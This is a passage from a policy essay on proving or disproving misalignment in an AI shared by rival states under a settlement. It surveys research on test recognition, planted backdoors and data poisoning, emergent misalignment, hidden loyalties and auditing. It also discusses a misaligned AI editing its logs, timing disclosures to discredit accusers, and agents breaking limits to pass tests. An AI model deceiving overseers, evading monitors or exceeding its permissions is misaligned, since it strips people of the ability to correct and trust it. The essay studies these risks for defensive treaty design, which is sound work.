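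It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the other episodes, but suspicion did not consistently change what models did. In one episode, a model guessed that it was expected to pour a dangerous liquid as part of the test, and it did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides, including an experiment in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But according to work summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models may learn about tests in training and behave more safely in them without ever mentioning that they are being tested. At least one outside evaluator has declined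 to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

If misaligned AIs can recognise a test, a clean result is weakened much more than a bad one. In the earlier invented example, a clean result from a test that catches 80 per cent of faults lowered a rival's estimate of misalignment from 27 to about 7 per cent. If half of the misaligned AIs recognised the test and behaved well, it would catch only 40 per cent, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent. A reported fault would still raise the estimate from 27 to about 88 per cent. This assumes that sound AIs don't mistake the test for a game and misbehave as a result. Li and colleagues mention that possibility, and an accused AI's defenders would surely raise it.

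Unlike today's testers, the parties to a settlement could replay years of the shared AI's real work to a copy of it. The copy would find these tests harder to recognise than today's, though a capable AI might still notice that its actions no longer had any effect.

### Examination of the internals

Investigators can record the numbers passing through a model's network as it runs and look for patterns that go with particular ideas, such as honesty or a certain country. They can also alter a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a pattern linked to one party's interests is active whenever the shared AI divides resources, and suppressing that pattern makes the division more even, investigators may infer that the AI favours that party. But the pattern may have an innocent explanation, because a model can represent an idea without having a related goal. For example, a model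 needs some representation of fraud to recognise a fraudulent letter, so finding that representation does not show that the model is defrauding anybody.

Anthropic tested such methods in 2025 on a model with a known fault. Researchers trained it to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams that didn't know about this objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. Because only one team lacked that access, the result can't show how much of the difference was due to access. Still, states that had designed a shared AI together would presumably have the weights and the data, provided that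 nobody had withheld anything.

Sheshadri and colleagues followed this up with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist admitting it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

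Tools that examined the models' internals did worse overall than the best outside methods. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, they were on average worse than chat alone. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. More access did not always help and sometimes distracted the investigator, which qualifies the apparent lesson of the 2025 audit that more access helps.

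A shared AI might favour one government's officials. One model had a similar fault: it gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator discovered this by making the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who said they worked for Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Examining the model's internals did not help. The same method might reveal favouritism in a shared AI, if its training had left a similar trace.

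These success rates are a poor guide to whether the investigator could support a real accusation. A government that named ten possible faults, only one of them correct, would not persuade its rival. Every model in the study had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. False accusations are a concern because when Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internals to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. A claimant could extract such a confession in good faith and present it as proof. The planted behaviours were also narrow additions to existing models, mostly to the same model, and may have been easier to find than a fault that arose by accident.

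### When the parties agree on what the AI did

Even perfect evidence about the AI's conduct might not settle whether it was misaligned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, to pass a test, but used means it had not allowed. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the tasks. Because misalignment is a matter of goals, a defender could argue that most of the agents were not misaligned. The answer depends on whether the limits on an agent's conduct count as part of its goal. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which is much harder to describe as pursuing the assigned goal.

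A settlement could state that its limits are part of the AI's goals, but no text will cover every case. Anthropic described a study that generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. Leading models, even those from the same company, responded very differently to many of them, and the study exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the written specification it examined. A single developer wrote that specification, and one negotiated by rival governments would probably be vaguer, since negotiators often agree on a word because each side can read it in its own way.

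Suppose a settlement requires a shared AI to divide 1,000 units of computing power between Country A and Country B "according to need". For six months, the AI gives A 620 units and B 380. Both countries have the logs and accept them as accurate, but B claims that the AI is misaligned.

B claims that the AI has broken the specification because it prefers A. To test this, the parties could give a copy of the AI the same requests with the countries' names swapped. If only the requests mattered, A's requests would still get 620 units under B's name. Suppose they get 540. If the two influences simply add up, the requests account for 80 of A's 120 units above an even split, and the name accounts for the other 40. Those 40 units support B's claim, though whether they are enough to act on depends on the standard of proof. They may also have an innocent cause. For instance, B's electricity supply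 may fail more often, and the AI may have learned to keep urgent work away from it. A result of 620 would help the AI's defenders, but it would not clear the AI if the copy had recognised the swap as a test.

The AI may have no preference and may have misread an ambiguous clause. "Need" could refer to the amount of work waiting, of which A has 62 per cent, or to the number of people, of whom B has 60 per cent. The AI used the first meaning. If the negotiators meant the second, B should have had 600 units, and the AI gave it 220 too few while trying to follow the clause. This would be a serious error but not misalignment. The remedy is for both countries to clarify the clause and see whether the AI moves to 400 units for A and 600 for B. If it kept finding new reasons to give A more, B's original charge would be much stronger. If it complied, it might have honestly misread the clause, or it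 might be misaligned and know that the parties were watching. A might also refuse to clarify a clause that benefits it, in which case B's dispute would be with A rather than the AI.

The clause may also be clear. Suppose the settlement defines need as the amount of work waiting, and B accepted this when its own queue was longer than A's. A's industry has since grown faster, so the AI favours A only because A does better under the agreed rule. B may fairly want to renegotiate or to leave openly, but it has no grounds for alleging misalignment. B could still reply that the AI gave A's companies better advice than B's and so helped to create the longer queue. That would bring back the charge of a broken specification, and the parties would have to examine years of advice instead of a single division of computing power.

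The logs are identical in all three versions. An opportunist in B's position would insist that the AI had broken the specification, because only that version would allow the use of the fallback clause. A sincere government that had lost 220 units to a misreading might well say the same, since the error and the preference would look alike from its side. The drafters could require a claimant to seek a joint clarification before alleging misalignment over an ambiguous clause. That would settle some disputes with little effort, but it would cause a delay in the cases where the AI really was misaligned.

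## Could that evidence be manufactured or suppressed?

In the dispute over computing power, both countries had accurate logs of an AI that neither had tampered with. A claimant that wanted to leave might manufacture evidence instead. It could present an altered copy of the shared AI, stage a test that would make even a sound AI misbehave, publish only the worst results, or plant a real fault while the parties were training the AI together. Researchers have altered models and planted faults in them for study, but no shared AI exists yet. A state that wanted to keep the settlement could hide evidence of a real fault, and a misaligned AI would also have an interest in hiding it.

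### An altered copy

A claimant could retrain a copy of the shared AI until it misbehaved and then present it as the original. The training material would not have to mention the misbehaviour. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding tasks so that it wrote programs with security flaws. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. A claimant could use this effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, to produce answers that would look spontaneous because nobody had scripted them.

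Later studies suggest that the effect is real but unreliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) produced it in a model with 14 billion parameters, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Forty good examples seemed to cure the model, but most of the improvement vanished once the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven from one question to the next. None of this would hinder a forger much, since it could make many copies and present the worst one.

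The known defences work only if the developer chooses to use them, so they would not stop a party that was trying to produce a misaligned copy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping the training early avoided the broad misalignment and kept, on average, 93 per cent of the skill. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) had the most success when it mixed in safety examples that aligned and misaligned models predict very differently.

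### Staged tests and selected results

A claimant could also manipulate the test rather than the AI. It might give the AI an impossible task, conflicting orders or heavy hints about what to do, and then report only the response. Discounting bad behaviour under strange conditions would guard against this, but it would sometimes excuse a real fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was on a fishing trip. Someone defending the model could easily have dismissed the fishing question as a trick.

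A better check is to put the same strange questions to models that the parties already trust. If those models misbehave too, the test is probably faulty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how misleading a test can be without this comparison. Lamerton and Roger trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to secretly encourage users to take extreme action for a particular politician's benefit. An automated auditor that knew exactly what to look for drew out the behaviour in 40 per cent of its 20 audits of the smallest trained model. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits of the same model without this training. A government that had audited only the model without the training could have sincerely but wrongly accused it of secret loyalty.

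A claimant can also mislead without staging anything, by disclosing genuine transcripts selectively. Suppose a sound AI says something alarming once in 1,000 conversations. A claimant that held 100,000 conversations with it would have about 100 genuine transcripts to publish, which would look damning to anyone who didn't know about the other 99,900. The choice of questions can also change a result a great deal, even when the researchers are honest. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the figure of 20 per cent for GPT-4o came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed beforehand, the rate was 6 per cent.

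### A fault planted in joint training

If a claimant plants a fault in the shared AI during training, its later claim of misalignment will be true. The claimant can wait years to "discover" the fault, until it wants to leave the settlement.

A fault can be planted in a model with very little data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used data poisoning, adding documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the pattern holds for much larger models, the parties could not rely on the volume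 of their data to dilute a planted fault. But gibberish is a crude fault, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a later study by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), did test this. It used 0.1 per cent of the training text to teach models to run a harmful command when they met a certain cue, then put them through three further stages of training on clean data. With the more effective of two cues, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. Without the cue, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

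Other faults may fade with further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tried to make models prefer one named entity to another. About 40 per cent of the effect survived further training in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent survived in models ten or twenty times larger. The two studies may have reached different results because a specific response to a rare cue is harder to overwrite than a general leaning, which ordinary training examples keep correcting. A specific response would be enough for a state that wanted an excuse to leave.

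Such a fault is also hard for anyone else to find. Lamerton and Roger's models displayed their loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met the right conditions. Yet five methods of questioning the models found nothing until the testers knew which politician the loyalty was to, and even then no method succeeded in more than 17 per cent of its attempts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports more success from examining the weights without running the model. This method recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 cases on two small models, but in none of 16 cases where whoever planted the trigger had prepared for the method.

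A claimant that went straight to a fault this well hidden would have to explain how it knew where to look. A sincere claimant could usually show a record of failed searches, but an opportunist could create the same record by running some pointless searches first. The fault also might not show who planted it. A claimant could give the shared AI a hidden loyalty to its rival's leaders, so that the AI really was misaligned but the evidence pointed to the wrong country.

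A planted fault is still a real one, so the other parties can't ignore it even if they prove who planted it. The drafters could borrow the treaty-law rule that a state may not rely on a change caused by its own breach, and bar a party that planted the fault from restarting its own system. But if the parties have to switch off the shared AI without a replacement, they will all restart their own systems, and the planter will have got what it wanted. To avoid this, they would need a repaired version of the shared AI, or a clean earlier one, that they could put into service quickly.

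### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all four tricks.

| Safeguard | Altered copy | Staged test | Selected results | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Sealed reference copies | Catch it | Allow a rerun | Allow the missing tests | Miss it, since every copy has the fault |
| Joint logs | Catch it if the retraining was logged | Show the conditions | Show the unpublished results | May show who supplied the data |
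| Tests fixed in advance | Miss it | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it only if a test includes the cue |
| Blind replication on a sealed copy | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Confirms the fault but not its author |

Before the shared AI started work, each party would use its own software to compute a cryptographic hash of the agreed weights, as described earlier, and all would sign it. Any copy a claimant presented would have to match that hash. The parties should also hash the AI's standing instructions and the software around it, because these can greatly change how the same weights behave. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when an instruction told it to format its answers like code.

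A matching fingerprint proves which file was tested, but not that the data centres are running it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using secure areas on the chips to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Each party would also hold a sealed copy, encrypted so that opening it required keys from all of them. This would stop a party from using the copy for its own purposes. The parties would have to open it in a data centre that they all trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They would also need a chain of custody, a signed record of everyone who had moved or opened each copy. Without one, the losing side could claim that somebody had switched the file.

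Copies sealed at several stages of training might show when a planted fault first appeared, but that timing could mislead investigators about its source. In Hu and colleagues' models, the harmful behaviour was rare after the poisoned first stage and emerged in the next stage, when clean data taught the models to act as agents. Investigators who relied on the timing would have blamed the clean data, and perhaps the country that supplied it.

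To trace a planted fault, the parties would need joint logs of who supplied each document and of every training run and test. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI to rate samples of their training data, and it picked out planted examples even when these were a small share, though less precisely as the share fell. Screening would also make planting riskier. If a filter caught 99 per cent of planted documents, a party that needed 250 to get through would have to submit about 25,000, and the filter would catch about 24,750 that the logs could trace to that party. Logging is weakest for text from the public web. In Hu and colleagues' scenario, an outsider posts material online and waits for a developer to collect it. The log would then record the website but not the state behind it.

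Fixing the tests in advance means agreeing, before anybody sees an answer, on the questions, the number of runs, the scoring method and what counts as a failure. This prevents a claimant from inventing a provocative test afterwards or picking only the favourable results. But an agreed list will miss a fault that nobody thought of, just as the questioning of Lamerton and Roger's models missed one. A claimant should therefore be able to add tests, provided that the testers also run them on trusted models. Some of the agreed questions should stay sealed, because a party that wanted to hide a fault could otherwise train the AI to pass them.

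In the last step, the other side repeats the test on a sealed copy. To guard against bias, the parties could give the testers the shared AI in a batch of unlabelled models, some known to be sound and some with planted faults. A biased laboratory could not condemn or clear the shared AI on purpose without knowing which model it was. Suppose the batch includes five sound models and five faulty ones, and the testers report faults in the shared AI and four of the faulty models, but in none of the sound ones. Their finding about the shared AI then deserves attention, but it would be worthless if they had also reported faults in four of the sound models.

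Five sound models are too few to prove much, however. A laboratory that cleared all five might still have a false-alarm rate as high as 45 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below 2 per cent, it would have to clear about 150 sound models without a mistake. The testers might also recognise the shared AI because it was much more capable than the rest. Making the other models from copies of the shared AI would solve that problem, but then none of them could be known to be sound, because the parties dispute whether the original is sound. Older and smaller models are easier to trust but make poor comparisons. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, for example, emergent misalignment appeared consistently only in very large models.

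### A party that benefits from the fault

A country that benefits from the shared AI has little reason to look for faults in it. If the AI gives Country A 620 of the 1,000 units of computing power, A might withhold its key to the sealed copies or lose some of the logs. It might also offer a quick repair, which would look cooperative but could hide the evidence.

Dubiński and colleagues made versions of GPT-4o misaligned by training them on insecure code, then trained them further on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The rate of misaligned answers on the usual test questions fell to about 0.1 per cent. When the models were given an instruction that resembled the original coding tasks, the rate was still 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for a model that had never had the bad training. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the bad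 behaviour is expected, so that it doesn't carry over to other situations. These models also passed the usual tests, but a harmless instruction, such as telling the model to be honest, could bring the misalignment back. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reduced this problem by also training the model on reports about itself.

A beneficiary could propose a repair in good faith and still leave a fault that is harder to find. The parties should therefore seal a dated copy of the AI before anyone repairs it, even if the claimant agrees to the repair.

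People may be harder to control than files. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and programmes that protect whistleblowers to be effective for verifying AI agreements, and note that both have strong precedents. At least a few engineers would know about a fault that their government had planted or covered up. Interviews would be much less useful if the fault had arisen by accident and nobody had noticed it.

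### The shared AI as an interested witness

If the shared AI is misaligned, it gains whenever the parties dismiss an alarm as a pretext. They could ask it whether the charge is true, but a sound AI and a misaligned one would both deny it, so a denial should not change the rival's estimate, which was 27 per cent in the earlier example. A confession seems more informative because it goes against the AI's interest, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that models sometimes confess to faults they do not have. A claimant that could plant a fault might also be able to plant a confession.

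A misaligned AI might be able to discredit a true alarm without lying. If its duties included monitoring the parties, it might know that the claimant had been doing forbidden research, and it could reveal this on the day of the alarm. The rival would probably conclude that the alarm was a pretext, although the claimant's research has no bearing on the AI's goals. The settlement could require the AI to report such research as soon as it found any. If the AI then disclosed the research months late, just when it needed to discredit its accuser, the delay would be evidence against it.

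Logs that only the shared AI controls cannot show that it behaved well, because it could have edited them to hide misconduct. Each party would need its own recorders on hardware the AI could not write to, and would have to compare its records regularly with the other parties' records. This would be expensive in an economy that the AI mostly ran, and the AI might still control the recorders' power supply or network.

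There would also be too many logs for people to read, and an AI reader might side with the accused AI, as one often did in the Hugging Face inquiry. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI could one day test other systems without revealing either side's secrets, but in this dispute the only AI that all the parties had agreed to trust would be the accused. The parties could keep some older, weaker models to read the logs, and add invented incidents to the logs to check that the models reported them. Even a model that found every invented incident might miss something that a far more capable AI had deliberately hidden.

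## How strong should the evidence have to be?

Even with good tests and accurate logs, the parties would often be unsure whether an alarm was true, and they would still have to decide what to do. How sure they need to be depends on the step they are considering. If the alarm is false, asking the shared AI's operators to explain a strange log entry wastes an afternoon, while restarting a national AI may reopen the arms race. They should therefore require much stronger evidence for a restart than for a request like this.

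### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the shared AI is misaligned, A the loss from acting on a false alarm, and B the loss that the parties avoid by acting on a true one. Acting avoids a loss of B with probability p and causes a loss of A with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)A, or equivalently if p > A / (A + B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 90. A joint pause, in which all the parties switch off the shared AI while they investigate, loses 1 if it is needless, so it is justified when the probability that the alarm is true is above 1/91, or about 1 per cent. Unilateral reactivation loses 60 if it is needless, because the rivals restart their systems too, so it is justified only when that probability is above 60/150, or 40 per cent. In the earlier example, a rival that allowed for opportunists thought an alarm 27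 per cent likely to be true. At that probability, a pause gains about 24 on average and reactivation loses about 20, so the alarm justifies a pause but not reactivation.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, criticises courts for not reasoning in this way. A civil court usually asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. A sensible doctor would not decide on surgery by that test alone, but would also consider how much the operation helps people who are ill and harms people who are healthy. Kaplow adds that high stakes alone do not justify a strict standard, because multiplying the losses on both sides by the same factor does not change the balance. Both sides of a dispute over a shared AI could cite the risk of extinction, since a renewed race might also produce a misaligned AI. A claimant that counted extinction on only one side, and so raised B from 90 to 9,000, would lower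 the threshold for a restart to 0.7 per cent and need hardly any evidence.

A pause avoids the loss only if investigators find the fault, so B has to reflect their chance of finding it. Without a lead, they might have one chance in 100, which would make B 0.9 and raise the threshold for a pause from 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of misalignment in the earlier example, set before anybody raised an alarm, would then not justify switching the AI off. An alarm that names a particular behaviour gives investigators something to test. If their test catches 80 per cent of faults, B is 72 and the threshold is 1.4 per cent.

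The harm from a pause is just as uncertain. If the AI ran most of the economy, the harm from stopping it might be 30 instead of 1. The threshold would then rise to 25 per cent, and the 27 per cent alarm would barely pass it. The parties could limit this harm by maintaining older systems that can run hospitals and power grids for a few weeks.

A pause that does little harm also weakens the case for a restart. If the pause would avoid 72 of the 90, a restart would avoid only 18 more, and would lose 59 more if the alarm is false. The restart is therefore better only if the chance of misalignment is above 77 per cent. A sincere claimant in the earlier example put that chance at 68 per cent. On that estimate, it should pause its AI if it can, and restart it only if no pause is available.

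These figures include everybody's losses. A claimant might bear only 10 of the 60 lost in a needless restart, and its own threshold would then be 10 per cent instead of 40. Even a sincere government would be tempted to restart on evidence that is too weak for the parties as a group, which is a good reason not to let each state set its own standard.

### A low bar attracts opportunists

In the formula, the credibility of an alarm is fixed, but governments would know the standard of evidence and adjust to it. Suppose the drafters learn that alarms are 27 per cent likely to be true and allow reactivation above 25 per cent, so that honest claimants can use the clause. If the easier exit doubles the share of opportunists from 10 to 20 per cent of parties, an alarm becomes only 17 per cent likely to be true, and every alarm fails, including the honest ones. If a standard of 40 per cent instead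 deterred enough opportunists to cut their share to 2 per cent, an alarm would be 51 per cent likely to be true and would pass.

The size of these shifts is guesswork, but Kaplow argues that any standard of proof causes such shifts and that the usual legal rules ignore them. In the cases he studies, a lower standard deters more people from harmful acts but also discourages innocent ones, because people fear mistaken punishment. A stricter standard can even produce more mistaken findings, since more innocent people then take part in the activity that courts examine. In a settlement, a strict standard might discourage a safety institute from reporting a weak but real sign of trouble, particularly if the settlement penalised failed claims.

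A low bar for a joint pause should attract fewer opportunists, because a pause does not give them back their own AI. A pause could still help a state that wanted to delay a rival's project or needed a few weeks without monitoring by the shared AI. Sixty needless pauses would also do as much harm as one needless restart.

### A ladder of responses

If each step has its own evidence threshold, the parties can start with steps that do little harm and go further only as the evidence gets stronger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists five responses to ambiguous signs that a state is breaking rules on AI: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary pause, and a partial penalty or threat. It does not set a threshold for each. The table adapts the list to a shared AI and adds reactivation. The losses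 in it are invented.

| Response | Loss if needless (A) | Loss avoided if the alarm is true (B) | Threshold | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% | One unexplained act in the logs |
| Focused investigation | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% | An explanation that does not fit the logs |
| More intrusive checks | 0.3 | 40 | 0.7% | A pattern across several acts |
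| Temporary joint pause | 1 | 90 | 1.1% | A failed test at one credible laboratory |
| Partial loss of the AI's powers | 10 | 90 | 10% | The same failure on a sealed copy |
| Unilateral reactivation | 60 | 90 | 40% | Failures at several laboratories using different methods |

The last column matters because governments might agree on what counts as a failed test, but would not agree on a probability to one decimal place. The thresholds for the first four steps are so low that almost any specific alarm would pass them all. It still makes sense to take those steps in order, because the answer to a question may make a search unnecessary. But if the alleged fault were dangerous enough, the parties could pause the AI first and ask their questions while it was off.

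Baker and colleagues note that a focused investigation burdens the state under inspection, which gives it a reason to keep good records. In more intrusive checks, a test that normally outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant" could give details, and inspectors might eventually read the code themselves. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases because of the economic cost, but they mean switching off one state's computers, whereas pausing a shared AI would affect every party. Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from dividing one large violation into several ambiguous ones. Nobody could be sure that a penalty would deter an AI whose goals were in dispute, so the table replaces partial penalties with the removal of some of the AI's powers, such as control of weapons.

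The 27 per cent alarm would justify every step except reactivation. During the pause, the rival could run its own test on a sealed copy. On the earlier figures, a reported fault would raise its estimate of the chance of misalignment to 94 per cent, enough to justify reactivation even if the pause could continue. A clean result would lower the estimate to 7 per cent, and the AI would get all its powers back. If half of misaligned AIs could recognise the test, a clean result would leave the estimate at 18 per cent. The AI could then return to ordinary work but would be kept away from weapons until the parties had a better test.

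### Who has to prove the case?

The burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The settlement could put it on the accuser, so the shared AI keeps running until someone shows it is misaligned. Or it could put it on the AI's operators, who could run the AI only while they can renew its safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them from operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

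Suppose an accuser must show that the chance of misalignment is above 40 per cent, while the operators must show in a safety case that it is below 2 per cent. If the evidence puts the chance at 27 per cent, neither side can prove its case. If the burden is on the accuser, the AI keeps running, which benefits any country the AI favours and a misaligned AI that hides its faults well. If the burden is on the operators, the AI stops. That helps a sincere government with a reasonable suspicion, but also an opportunist, who only has to create doubt or obstruct the tests that the safety case relies on.

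A sound AI might also fail to qualify because the tests were too weak. If the chance of misalignment starts at 5 per cent, a clean result from a test that catches 80 per cent of faults lowers it to about 1.1 per cent, which is good enough. If half of misaligned AIs recognised the test, the chance would fall only to 3.1 per cent, and the operators would have to find other evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* recounts an objection by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If a rumour makes it only slightly probable that a defendant spent the night in a bar, the rules of probability make it highly probable that he did not, even though the rumour is hardly strong evidence of that. Similarly, an accuser's failure to prove misalignment is not a good safety case.

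The 27 per cent figure has a related weakness, because it depends heavily on how often states of a certain kind raise false alarms and is based on little evidence about this particular AI. Legal scholars discuss an imaginary town where one company owns 80 per cent of the buses. An unidentified bus injures a woman, and most people feel that she should not win her case against the company on that statistic alone. Their unease makes sense when a court is assigning blame, but it is a poor reason to ignore the odds when deciding whether to pause a machine for three weeks. For steps that are hard to reverse, though, the parties should ask how easily new evidence would change their estimate. If a single test could move it to either 94 or 7 per cent, the estimate is too unstable to justify restarting a national AI.

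Kaplow treats licences and drug approvals separately from punishment because they concern future conduct. A drug regulator considers how large the benefits and harms are, as well as whether the drug is more than 50 per cent likely to do good. It may approve a drug that helps a minority of patients if the benefit is large and the side effects are mild. The decision on a renewed safety case would be of this kind, and it should likewise count what the parties lose if they switch off a sound AI.

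The drafters could set different burdens for different decisions, requiring a renewed safety case for the AI to keep running and proof from the accuser before a state could restart its own system. If the safety case lapsed, the parties would pause the shared AI or return to an earlier version, and an opportunist who had blocked the renewal would still not be free to leave. A pause lasting months would strain this arrangement, since every government would then have an honest reason to want its own AI back. Obstruction could also count against whoever was responsible. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections a refusal to cooperate may create a presumption of a violation. A country that benefited from the AI and withheld its key to a sealed copy could face a presumption that the alarm was true, while a claimant that hid its test records could face a presumption that it was false.

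### A security exception and two mergers

Trade law has already dealt with a state that cited security to justify setting aside its obligations. In the *Russia – Traffic in Transit* case of 2019, a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered Russian limits on Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia made the lorries and trains detour through Belarus and banned some goods altogether. It relied on an exception that lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a commentary on the case, says this was the first WTO panel report to discuss the exception. The United States had argued that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies and that no panel may review its decision, according to the Canadian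 Bar Association's *WTO panel*.

The panel rejected that view but left states considerable freedom. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that there was, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. A state could generally define its own security interests if it did so in good faith and did not simply relabel a trade interest. The less the emergency resembled armed conflict, the more precisely the state had to explain its security interests. The measures then had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests. If they did, the state alone judged whether they were necessary. Russia won, even though the panel found its explanation only "minimally satisfactory".

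Ukraine told the panel that Russia's 2016 restrictions were retaliation for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel called this a partial explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards Europe was itself connected to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the ruling, finds that Russia had "obvious economic motivations". It calls the panel's reasoning on plausibility circular and argues for a stricter test.

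A standard of good faith and minimum plausibility would let most opportunists through, because a state that wanted to leave a settlement could nearly always find one worrying test result. That standard might be enough for a joint pause, but it would be much too weak for reactivation. It would be more useful to divide the questions as the panel did. A fallback clause could let an outside body decide whether the AI had failed an agreed test, just as the panel decided whether there was an emergency. The drafters should also leave out phrases like "which it considers necessary", because those words gave Russia the last say on necessity. A state would need to explain an alarm about a pattern inside the AI's network much more fully than one about something the AI had visibly done.

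Merger agreements often let a buyer withdraw before the deal closes if it can prove that the target company has suffered a "material adverse effect", a serious and lasting loss of value. *Drafting Considerations from the MAC Decision* (Weinstein, Epstein and Soran, 2018) reports that in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) the Delaware Court of Chancery found, for the first time, a material adverse effect that entitled the buyer to terminate. Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, a maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion. Akorn's revenue then fell by 25 per cent and its operating income by 105 per cent, turning its profit into a loss, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds a Material Adverse Effect and Permits Termination*. Fresenius had an obvious motive to escape the deal, but this did not count against it once it had proved its ground. A demanding standard can therefore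 allow a true claim to succeed when the evidence is as clear as a set of accounts, but evidence about an AI's goals would rarely be that clear.

Elon Musk's attempt to back out of his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022 looks more like a pretext, although no court decided whether he had a valid ground. He claimed that Twitter had misled him about how many of its users were bots. His lawyers asked the Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) to make Twitter hand over information behind its published estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of accounts were false or spam. Twitter called his exit strategy "a model of hypocrisy", since he had given removing spam as a reason for buying the company. It also argued, in a filing reproduced in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), that the agreement never mentioned spam accounts and that Musk had waived the usual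 chance to inspect the business before signing. A state that signed knowing of a weakness in the shared AI would face the same reply if it later claimed to have discovered it.

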